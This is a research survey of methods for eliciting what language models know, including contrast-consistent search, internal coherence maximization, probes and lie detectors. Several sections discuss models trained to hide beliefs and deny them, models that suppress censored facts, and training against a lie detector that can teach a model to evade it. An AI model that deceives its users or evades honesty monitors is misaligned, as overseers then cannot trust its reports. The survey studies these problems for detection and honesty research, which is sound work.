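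A consistency check compares a reporter's answers about similar situations. If two break-ins are nearly identical but the tampering is obvious in one and hidden in the other, a reporter that mentions only the obvious tampering looks suspicious. One of the prize entries developed this idea with a hypothetical thief who raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until the movement falls between two frames. The direct translator's answers barely change as the thief gets faster, but the human simulator's switch abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". The Alignment Research Center replied that two situations can be close in the predictor's internal state but far apart in reality. For example, if the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the internal state but reverses the meaning.

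A more general objection to consistency checks is that a reporter could learn to look consistent on every check that people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. The difficulty of this strategy would depend mostly on the human's model of the world, so if the predictor is large enough, the strategy could be easier than translation. They call this argument "very far from watertight".

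The counterexamples prove less than their number suggests, because each describes a predictor that could be built, without evidence that training produces such predictors. Several remedies also narrow the conditions under which training would produce a human simulator. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists. Another response is to avoid translation by estimating probabilities for claims stated in words from the start.

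### Models trained to err when they see a name

Experiments can test whether real models keep the truth in a readable form. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice but followed a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. When checking addition, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Since the same model answers correctly for Alice, there was good reason to think it could also work out the truth for Bob.

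They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In the hardest test, they trained on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and evaluated on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true example a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that learned Bob's labels scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between those two scores. Without the shift from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89%.

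Probes on the middle layers usually matched the truth whichever name was in the prompt, while those on later layers sometimes matched what the model was about to output. With one model, using many styles of prompt instead of one cut the average recovery from 63% to 41%. Contrast-consistent search, which looks for a signal that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, recovered 54% when fitted to Alice's easy questions and 15% when fitted to all the data.

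Mallen and colleagues also tried flagging untrustworthy answers without correcting them. They recorded normal activity on Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new example departed from it. The best versions of this detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

These experiments are good evidence that training a model to give false answers need not erase the true ones. They are weaker evidence about the two reporters, because Alice never makes a mistake. A probe that learned to predict Alice's labels and a probe that learned to read the truth would give identical answers, even on the hard questions. The false answers the probes had to avoid were the model's own outputs in Bob's contexts. A closer test would train the probes on labels with typical human errors and check whether the probes repeat those errors.

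### Describing the evaluator to the model

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tried to use a model's ability to simulate its evaluator. During training, each prompt describes the flawed evaluator who will score the answer. After training, developers instead describe an evaluator who cannot be fooled. If the model has learned to satisfy whichever evaluator the prompt describes, it should now draw on everything it knows.

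In their main test, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned s points, where s was the evaluator's suggestibility. Training used values of s from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt stated the value. The researchers then tested the model with a description of an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all. It wrongly agreed with the user in 21.6% of cases, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Three of the nine training runs failed to learn the behavior.

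The ground truth here is arithmetic, so the scores are reliable, but the training signal contained more information about the truth than the set-up suggests. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned more reward than accepting it, and the model could tell from the description when this was true. The model therefore extrapolated from fairly strict evaluators to a stricter one. If every available evaluator shared a misconception, no description would identify the cases where the truth earns more reward, and someone would have to know about the misconception to describe an evaluator without it.

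### Testing whether a model hides what it knows

To test elicitation properly, researchers must know what is true and whether the model knows it. The simplest way is to plant a secret. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, and they recovered it by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) also covers models trained to conceal an encoded instruction or the user's gender. Researchers who plant a secret know the right answer for certain, but hints can make the word easy to guess from the model's outputs alone.

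Censorship provides a more natural case. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they hold the facts and that training has taught them to suppress them. Three techniques most reliably made the answers more truthful:

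- having the model continue plain text without the usual chat format;
- showing it examples of truthful answers first;
- fine-tuning it on honest answers about unrelated topics.

None of the methods removed all the falsehoods. A censored model asked to judge its own answers did nearly as well as an uncensored model.

The answer key for this study came from another model, GPT-4.1-mini. Casademunt and colleagues collected more than 1,500 facts from its answers, kept only those that appeared in at least three of 20 answers to a question, and had a second model verify them. Requiring repetition filters out occasional errors but not those the model makes consistently, so the key depends on the second model to catch those.

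Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, took a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, then asked again under pressure and looked for a contradiction. They fine-tuned models to recognize such lies. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types used in training, but was only 0.70–0.75 on new types, barely above what the same model achieved when the researchers simply asked it. The labels were also unreliable, and about 25% changed when a stronger model reviewed them, partly because a model may change its answer at random or get caught up in a role.

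*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) looked for firmer evidence of belief. The researchers trained 13 models to act on a hidden belief or habit and deny it when asked, and kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning revealed the concealed information. They also checked some of the models on unfamiliar tasks. One model that denied knowing the user's gender still chose feminine endings when it translated the user's sentence into French. Three detectors that had worked on models instructed to lie did much worse on these models. The figures are median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rates for lies and for honest answers, and guessing scores 0.5.

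| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies instilled by training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Replies to unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A separate AI judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected responses in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues point out that this circularity is hard to avoid. Researchers can't prove that a model believes what it denies unless some method already reveals the belief, so they can't test detectors on beliefs that no method reveals.

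### Training for honesty

Honesty training is meant to make a model's answers match its beliefs. Anthropic's *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* reports that fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised honest answers from 27% to 65% across five test settings, which still left more than a third of the answers dishonest.

Using a lie detector as the reward can also teach a model to evade the detector instead of being honest. The research organization FAR.AI found that training against a detector can produce either result. The detector has the same weakness as a human rater, because the model can earn the reward by seeming honest. In *Avoiding AI Deception*, FAR.AI describes detectors that catch 95–99% of deceptive responses, but a detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work as a training objective.

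Even perfect honesty would not make a model accurate. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty and accuracy separately, and larger models scored higher on accuracy without becoming more honest. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception can pass an honesty test if it gives the same false answer when asked neutrally and under pressure.

### Why elicitation cannot exceed the model's own knowledge

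Elicitation can pass all three bars only where the model has inferred more accurate answers than its sources give. If a model has inferred the correct answer to 60% of the shared-error questions in the running case, a perfect direct translator will be right on 60% of them, far more often than a single source or the majority. If the model has learned the misconception instead, the direct translator and the human simulator will give the same false answer.

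The model in the vault example could plausibly know more than people do because its predictor learns from video, which records some consequences of what happened whether or not anyone understood them. A language model learns mostly from what people wrote. It may still know better than most people because experts wrote more on the subject, or because it combined facts that no single person had put together. On a question where neither has happened, the model may have no better answer to elicit.

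## Finding truth in a model's activations through logical consistency

A probe trained on human labels can learn to predict what people would say, including their mistakes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) proposes contrast-consistent search (CCS), which avoids this problem by using no labels. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so a model's representation of truth should take opposite values for the two. CCS searches the model's activations for a signal with this property, on the assumption that few other signals would have it.

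### How contrast-consistent search works

The method needs a set of yes-or-no questions but no answers to them.

1. Write out each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair, and exactly one of them is true.
2. Run both versions through the model and record its activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". This normalization is meant to remove the most obvious difference within each pair, which is the final word.
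4. Train a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Its output is p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version.

Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average over all pairs of

L = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term rewards confidence. Without it, a probe could minimize the loss by outputting 0.5 for everything. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. Two outputs of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, and outputs of 1 and 0 give a loss of zero. To answer a question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 here, and answers yes if the result is above 0.5.

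### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, with tasks such as judging movie reviews and choosing the ending of a story. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on nine of the datasets. Across the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias toward one label. A probe trained on true labels reached 83.7%. CCS was also about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt as the models' own answers were.

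Another test placed absurd answers before each question, such as a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. One model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, while the probe on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model may still have represented the right answers while giving wrong ones, or the added text may simply have confused it, since correct answers in the same position had a similar effect. For most of the other models, the answers barely changed.

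A simpler method did nearly as well, with an average accuracy of 70.1%. It takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction in which these differences vary most (the top principal component). Since this method does not enforce consistency, most of the success of CCS may come from the contrast pairs rather than the logical rule.

### Why consistency does not single out truth

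Any property that divides questions into two groups can satisfy the loss perfectly. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove this in one line. Let h be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, for any reason at all, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If a probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, then

L = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0.

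Their second theorem covers imperfect probes. Take any probe and any list of answers, and replace p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on the questions where the probe disagrees with the list. The new probe gives exactly the listed answers, and its loss is unchanged. (The theorem uses a corrected loss, because the original slightly favors low outputs.)

The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's direction stands for truth. If the probe gives 0.2 to "yes" and 0.9 to "no", swapping the two outputs changes its answer from "no" to "yes" but leaves the loss the same. Burns and colleagues used labels to choose the end that gave the higher accuracy, so no probe can score below 50%. They also described a way to choose without labels. If the probe puts statements A and B on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so "A and B" must be false and "A or B" must be true. The probe's outputs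 for these combined statements then show which end stands for truth, provided that the model can evaluate them.

The theorems show that arbitrary probes with a low loss exist, but not that training finds them. A linear probe can only read a property that the activations represent along some direction. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain which direction it is likely to find. Let X and Y be the positions of a pair's two activations along a direction. After normalization both average zero, so

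Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY].

The first two terms are large when activations lie far from the center, where a probe is confident. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, as consistency requires. A direction with high variance therefore tends to have a low loss. As a result, CCS favors salient features, those the model represents strongly, whether or not they relate to truth.

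### The probe that found a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distracting features to the prompts. In one experiment with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, they ended each movie-review prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to 50%, and many probes instead identified the added word 100% of the time.

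Surprisingly, CCS can find the word even though the same word appears in both halves of a pair. Laurito and colleagues suggest that it can do this because models also represent combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "Banana". Suppose the two activations in a pair differ by d + e when the word is "Banana" and by d − e when it is "Shed". Normalization removes the average difference, d, and leaves +e for "Banana" and −e for "Shed". The remaining signal flips between the two halves of each pair and perfectly separates the two words.

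In a more realistic experiment, the prompt described a character as an expert on movie reviews and stated her opinion of each one. The researchers chose these opinions at random. The probes predicted her opinion accurately but the review's actual sentiment poorly. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected only whether the last word of the prompt matched the word in her opinion, so the result doesn't prove that the probes read a representation of her beliefs.

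That explanation doesn't work for an experiment in which the character's opinion was never stated. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt showed a character who always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer when the topic was a company but were accurate on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly kept giving the correct answer.

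These effects depend on the model. Laurito and colleagues found that few probes on Mistral-7B followed the stated opinion, though many no longer matched the review's sentiment, and they could not reproduce the company result on three models. CCS can also fail without distractions. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, applied it to simple factual statements and their negations, using a model with 33 billion parameters. The probes' losses were close to perfect, between 0.003 and 0.013, but their accuracy was 50–57%. In two of the three layers tested, the probes had learned which statement contained a "not", the difference that normalization was supposed to remove.

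### When a representation counts as a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better engineering would not fix the problem, because too many properties besides truth are coherent. One is being believed by most people. When most people believe a statement, they usually disbelieve its negation, so this property, like truth, usually applies to one and not the other. Checking more laws of probability rules out some of these properties but leaves many others.

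They also object to reading the probe's outputs as the model's degrees of belief. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards certainty even when the model is unsure. The loss is not a proper scoring rule, and at best the probe shows which answer the model favors.

Language models may still have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann reject the argument, made by some researchers, that a system trained only to predict words cannot track truth. They reply that tracking truth could help a model predict words. Natural selection favored reproduction, yet humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so was useful. Whether language models do the same is an empirical question.

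Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for answering it. A representation can satisfy each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it obeys logic and probability, extends to combined statements such as "A and B", and doesn't change when a sentence is rephrased.
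- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its outputs, so altering it should change them in the expected way.

CCS tests only a small part of coherence. Requiring a representation to be accurate, coherent, applicable across subjects and used by the model is stricter than requiring any one of these, but it may still not distinguish truth from popular belief. Researchers can measure accuracy only on settled questions, where popular belief is usually true. A representation of popular belief could also be coherent and apply across subjects, and using it would help a model predict human writing.

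Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief should also stay stable over time. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) shows that directions separating factual from non-factual answers at the start of a conversation may no longer do so after a long discussion of, for example, the model's consciousness. This also happened with directions found by CCS.

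### Repairs and what they gained

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features before training the probe. They averaged the two activations in each pair, which cancels whatever flips within the pair, including truth. They then grouped pairs with similar averages and normalized each group separately. When the "Banana" and "Shed" pairs are in different groups, subtracting each group's average removes the leftover signal. The table shows accuracy on Mistral-7B.

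| Prompt | CCS | CCS with grouping | Probe trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with a random word added | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Reviews with a character's opinion | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| True-or-false claims, plain prompt | 66% | 65% | 81% |
| The same claims, with a careful professor's instructions | 76% | 76% | 81% |

Grouping recovers much of the accuracy lost to the distractions, but it doesn't make the probe less sensitive to the prompt. The probe trained on labels was equally accurate with and without the professor, so the information was available both times, and CCS found it less reliably with the plain prompt. Grouping also removes only features that are the same in both halves of a pair. Popular belief flips between the halves, as truth does, so it cancels out of the averages and grouping doesn't remove it.

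Another approach is to add more logical constraints. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (2023) extends the method from yes-or-no questions to rankings, where the model's comparisons of several items must be consistent with each other. More constraints should exclude arbitrary features like "Banana". Farquhar and colleagues doubt that these constraints would exclude the beliefs of a simulated person, since a reasonable person's beliefs are also consistent.

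Newer benchmarks suggest that the original version of CCS is also not very accurate. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), CCS with the best layer and the better of the two signs scored 67% on judging solutions to mathematics problems, 63% on questions that invite common misconceptions and 53% on comparing chatbot answers. A method that searches for mutually coherent labels scored 77%, 91% and 68% on the same tasks.

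Another fix drops the assumption that a model must treat every statement as true or false. For example, neither Staakess nor Marbate exists, so a model should support neither the claim that the city of Staakess is in Marbate nor its negation. But a probe that outputs 0.1 for both has a CCS loss of 0.65, while one that picks an answer at random with full confidence has a loss of zero.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained probes to sort statements into true, false and neither. They tested 16 models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, using invented names for the "neither" group. Ordinary two-way probes often confidently classified the "neither" statements as true or false. The three-way probe was more accurate and transferred better between subjects, partly because it uses every token of a statement instead of only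 the last.

The directions for "true" and "false" also were not opposites, although CCS treats them as two ends of one line. Shifting the activations along the "true" direction changed the probability of correct completions more than that of random ones, which is evidence that the model uses this direction. Another probe had almost as large an effect but generalized poorly, so influence on the output is not enough to identify truth either.

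However, the three-way probe needs labeled examples of all three kinds, so it loses the main advantage of CCS. Its "neither" category may also partly reflect unfamiliar words rather than missing evidence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say their invented statements need further validation.

### Comparing likelihoods instead of activations

A model's output probabilities may contain a similar contrast, with no need for a probe. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, measure how likely a model is to produce the same claim after a description of factual statements and after a description of non-factual ones. The evidence for the claim is

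E = log q(claim | factual) − log q(claim | non-factual),

and Bayes' rule converts it to a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−(E + α)), where α is the prior log odds that a claim is true. They divide each log-likelihood by the number of tokens and average over five wordings of the descriptions. If the results are −2.0 and −2.4, E is 0.4, and with even prior odds the claim has a 60% probability of being true.

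The subtraction cancels influences that affect both likelihoods equally. A rare name, for example, makes a claim less likely under either description. If the errors in the two log-likelihoods have the same mean, the same standard deviation s and correlation ρ, and the prior is right, then

calibration error ≤ (s / 2√2) · √(1 − ρ).

For s = 1, the bound falls from 0.35 when the errors are unrelated to 0.11 when ρ = 0.9.

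Srey and colleagues tested the method on 48,680 statements in eight languages. Its calibration gap, the average difference between stated confidence and how often the statements were true, was 0.115, compared with 0.129 for the best alternative. It ranked true claims above false ones about as well as its strongest competitor, with an average AUROC of 0.69. The AUROC was 0.78 in English but only 0.58 in Hindi, even though Hindi had the smallest calibration gap. The average squared error across languages was 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, so the good calibration mostly reflects probabilities near 50%.

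The cancellation doesn't help with the shared errors in the running case. People who repeat a misconception usually present it as fact, so it is more likely under the factual description and less likely under the other description.

### When popular belief is more salient than truth

In the running case, suppose the model represents both the true answer and the answer that most of the five sources give. Both have opposite values on the two statements in every contrast pair, so a perfect probe for either has a loss of zero. If the model represents the majority's answer more strongly, CCS is likely to find that answer instead of the true one. The probe then gives the same answers as a majority vote, even though it was trained without labels.

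The usual evaluation chooses whichever sign makes the probe more accurate, which could hide what had happened. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the probe is right 44.7% of the time, so the evaluation would reverse its answers and report 55.3%. A developer who instead set the sign using well-known facts would keep the majority's answers, including their errors.

If truth is the more salient feature, the same method can correct shared errors wherever the model has inferred the right answer. The choice of questions and prompts affects which feature is more salient, but without labels a developer can't easily tell which one the probe detects.

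Farquhar and colleagues report that Collin Burns's answer to this problem was that few features behave like truth, so people could list the candidates and pick out the model's own knowledge. They expect the list to be long, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict what they write. A few labels could narrow down even a long list. Three questions can distinguish eight candidates if each question splits the remaining candidates in half. But someone must know the right answers to questions on which the candidates disagree. Questions about misconceptions that scientists have corrected would separate truth from popular belief, but not from what scientists believe.

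## Training a model on labels it finds mutually coherent

CCS requires only that a statement and its negation get opposite answers, and many properties besides truth satisfy that. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), proposed in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, adds the stronger requirement that the model be able to predict each question's label from the labels of the other questions in the set. Developers then train the model on the labels that best meet both requirements, so nobody has to supply an answer.

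### How ICM chooses labels

Suppose a developer has thousands of unlabeled claims and wants to mark each one true or false. ICM gives a set of labels D the score

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled claims) − I(D).

The sum measures mutual predictability. For each claim xᵢ, a base model assigns a probability to the label yᵢ, given the other claims and their labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem that are both marked true. The constant α sets the relative weight of the two terms.

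The sum is high when one familiar concept accounts for all the labels. Take four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests. The labels "false, true, false, true" fit the ordinary idea of harmlessness. If the model gives each label a probability of 90% after seeing the other three, the sum is −0.42. The labels "false, true, true, false" are also consistent, but no familiar concept produces them. If the model gives each of these a probability of 50%, the sum is −2.77.

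Giving every claim the same label would also make the labels easy to predict, and the penalty for contradictions is there to prevent this. It is a weak penalty. At the starting value of α = 50, raising one label's probability from 90% to 94% outweighs a contradictory pair, so the search also repairs contradictions directly:

1. Give random labels to eight randomly chosen claims.
2. Pick another claim, or one labeled earlier, and give it the label that the model considers likelier in light of the rest.
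3. If the new label contradicts another, try every consistent combination for the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U by d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T), where T falls as the search goes on.

With the published settings, the search accepts a 5-point drop in the score 61% of the time at the first step and 6% of the time at the hundredth. It has to accept some drops because every label adds a negative term to the sum. A new label with a probability of 90% lowers the score by 5.3 points unless it makes the other labels more predictable. The search takes two to four steps per claim on average, and developers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

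### Results against correct labels and human labels

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 base models on three tasks. In GSM8K-verification, the model judges whether a solution to a school math problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges whether an answer to a question that invites a misconception is true, and in Alpaca, it chooses which of two chatbot answers is more helpful and harmless. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on labels from different sources.

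| Task | No training | Correct or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-verification | 48% | 78.1% (correct) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 92.0% (correct) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 65.5% (crowd workers) | 65.2% | 68.0% |

Training on ICM's labels works nearly as well as training on correct labels in the first two tasks, and better than training on crowd labels in the third, Alpaca. But Alpaca's answer key is the majority vote of four people, while each crowd label used for training came from one person. The result therefore shows that a model trained on ICM's labels predicts the majority vote better than one trained on individual judgments. It can't show that ICM is more accurate than pooled human judgment, because the answer key is itself made from pooled human judgment.

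A fourth task provides better evidence that ICM can exceed human accuracy. The model had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written, and the correct labels came from the bloggers' self-reported gender. Human annotators were right 60% of the time. A model trained on ICM's labels was right 79.7% of the time, compared with 80.5% for one trained on the correct labels.

ICM's labels also worked better than randomly corrupted labels of equal accuracy, so robustness to label noise does not fully explain the result. Starting the search with eight wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately. Removing the consistency rule did little harm on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca it nearly always led the search to give every pair the same label.

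The researchers also used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on the labeled pairs, and used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from a reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so this comparison doesn't measure truth directly.

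ICM fails when the intended concept is not salient to the model. In one test, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and ICM did no better than chance.

### Simpler methods that do nearly as well

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tested which parts of ICM matter. Their simplest method puts a few examples with random labels in the prompt. Another, bootstrapping, has the model label some claims without examples, uses those labels as examples for a new batch, and repeats. For each method, they measured how much it closed the performance gap between an untrained model and one given correct labels.

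| Method | Labels used in the prompt | Labels used for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with contradictions removed | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Examples with random labels help because they show the model what kind of question it has to answer and in what format, even though the labels contain no information about which claims are true. On Alpaca, one example with a random label worked almost as well as many with correct labels. On GSM8K, random labels left accuracy at about 61%, while correct ones raised it to about 68%, and bootstrapping closed much of the difference.

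Much of ICM's success may therefore come from making the task clear to a model that can already do it. This explanation also fits the results Shrivastava and colleagues got when they increased the training data from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples. Accuracy with correct labels rose by about 10 points, probably because the model was learning something new. The unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy when the model kept relabeling its own training data.

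They also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA experiment. Its consistency rule groups the answers to each question by whether they are true. For example, London, Rome and Moscow are all wrong answers to a question about the largest European city that is not a capital. The rule requires them to have the same label, so recognizing one wrong answer reveals the others. This uses the answer key and could inflate the 90.9% figure, but removing the rule had little effect, which suggests that it doesn't explain most of the result.

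ICM was also hard to reproduce. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 examples. They would have needed correct labels to identify the peak and stop there.

### Coherent labels can be coherently wrong

Suppose the model in the running case can label questions by the truth or by the most common belief among its sources. Neither set of labels contains a contradiction. If the model is more familiar with popular belief, it might predict each label from the others with 95% probability when the labels follow popular belief, and with 85% when they follow the truth. Over 1,000 questions, the log probabilities would sum to −51 for popular belief and −163 for the truth, so ICM would select the popular-belief labels and train the model to repeat them.

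Mutual predictability excludes arbitrary properties that satisfy the CCS loss, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. It can still select the beliefs of a person or a group, because these are also predictable from one another.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to a collection of everyday moral judgments. For each of the four models tested, ICM's labels agreed with the collection at least 81% of the time. Its compilers describe the collection as a record of what participants thought, not as a standard of right and wrong. The same method that recovers correct answers in arithmetic therefore recovers common opinion on moral questions.

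The TruthfulQA results are some evidence to the contrary, since the model labeled popular misconceptions as false. However, these were only misconceptions that informed writers have already corrected.

### Stress tests with a more salient feature than truth

Standard benchmarks are unusually favorable to unsupervised methods because truth is typically the most salient feature, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces datasets that lack these properties.

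The experiments used Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, which judged claims without writing out any reasoning. They tested prompts with no examples, random labels or bootstrapped labels, and probes that used CCS, principal components or labels from an easier task. For comparison, some prompts and probes used the correct labels. The experiments did not test ICM or any method that fine-tunes the model, so the results are relevant to ICM mainly because they cover bootstrapping, a related method that needs less compute.

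In the first test, an 8-billion-parameter model had to identify the correct solution to a GSM8K problem from a pair. Adding a sentence in which the user says a professor gave one of the two solutions' answers, chosen at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation in one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. An authority's opinion was apparently much more salient to the model than punctuation or grammar. Grouping similar pairs before training the probe, as Laurito and colleagues proposed, made no appreciable difference.

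The second test used political statements labeled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning, and the two labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers mostly followed political leaning, as they should. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers from every method except ensembles of principal-component probes still agreed more with political leaning than with the facts.

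A small model may be unable to tell which political statements are true, so some loss of accuracy was likely with any method. The more serious problem is that the methods' answers fit a different question from the one in the prompt. The same thing happened with online comments. When the prompt was about sexual explicitness, most methods' answers matched toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely. Bootstrapping did better on these comments.

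### Unbalanced data and questions without answers

A developer without labels also doesn't know how many of the training examples are true. When Canavan and colleagues trained probes only on correct GSM8K solutions, the CCS and principal-component probes became much less accurate. We would expect this from the normalization step. If every solution is correct, adding "true" always produces a true statement and adding "false" always produces a false one. Subtracting each group's average then removes the difference between truth and falsehood along with the difference between the words.

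By the same reasoning, the probes should fail when every solution is incorrect, but they did as well as with balanced data, or better. Canavan and colleagues call this result surprising, and it suggests that the account of normalization is incomplete.

Detecting rare threats is a more practical case of imbalance. Models had to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from ones that download and run malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75.

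For the third challenge, they mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the values. They measured this by the share of the total variance in scores that comes from variation among the mathematics solutions:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / (½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²),

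where G and P are the scores for mathematics and politics, and μ is the average of each. If a method scores half the items in each group +2 and the other half −2, its relative confidence is 50%. If the political scores are only +0.2 and −0.2, it is 99%.

Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. The CCS probe had partly learned to separate mathematics from politics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, reports that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. The prompts allowed only true or false, and the methods treated opinions much like facts.

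### Easy-to-hard training and ensembles

People can label easy questions reliably even when they can't label hard ones. Easy-to-hard training uses the easy labels to show the model which concept matters and relies on the model to apply it to harder questions. Mallen and colleagues had some success with this approach on their "quirky" models. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger and tested it on the harder tasks.

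The probe avoids the imbalance problem because it is never trained on the hard examples. On the malware task it reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. It still followed political leaning when the prompt asked about facts, and it was still overconfident about value judgments.

Labels on easy questions can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for popular belief. Nearly everyone who understands a comparison of two numbers gets it right, so both probes would fit the labels perfectly. The labels can still rule out probes that track politics or punctuation, provided those features don't happen to match the answers.

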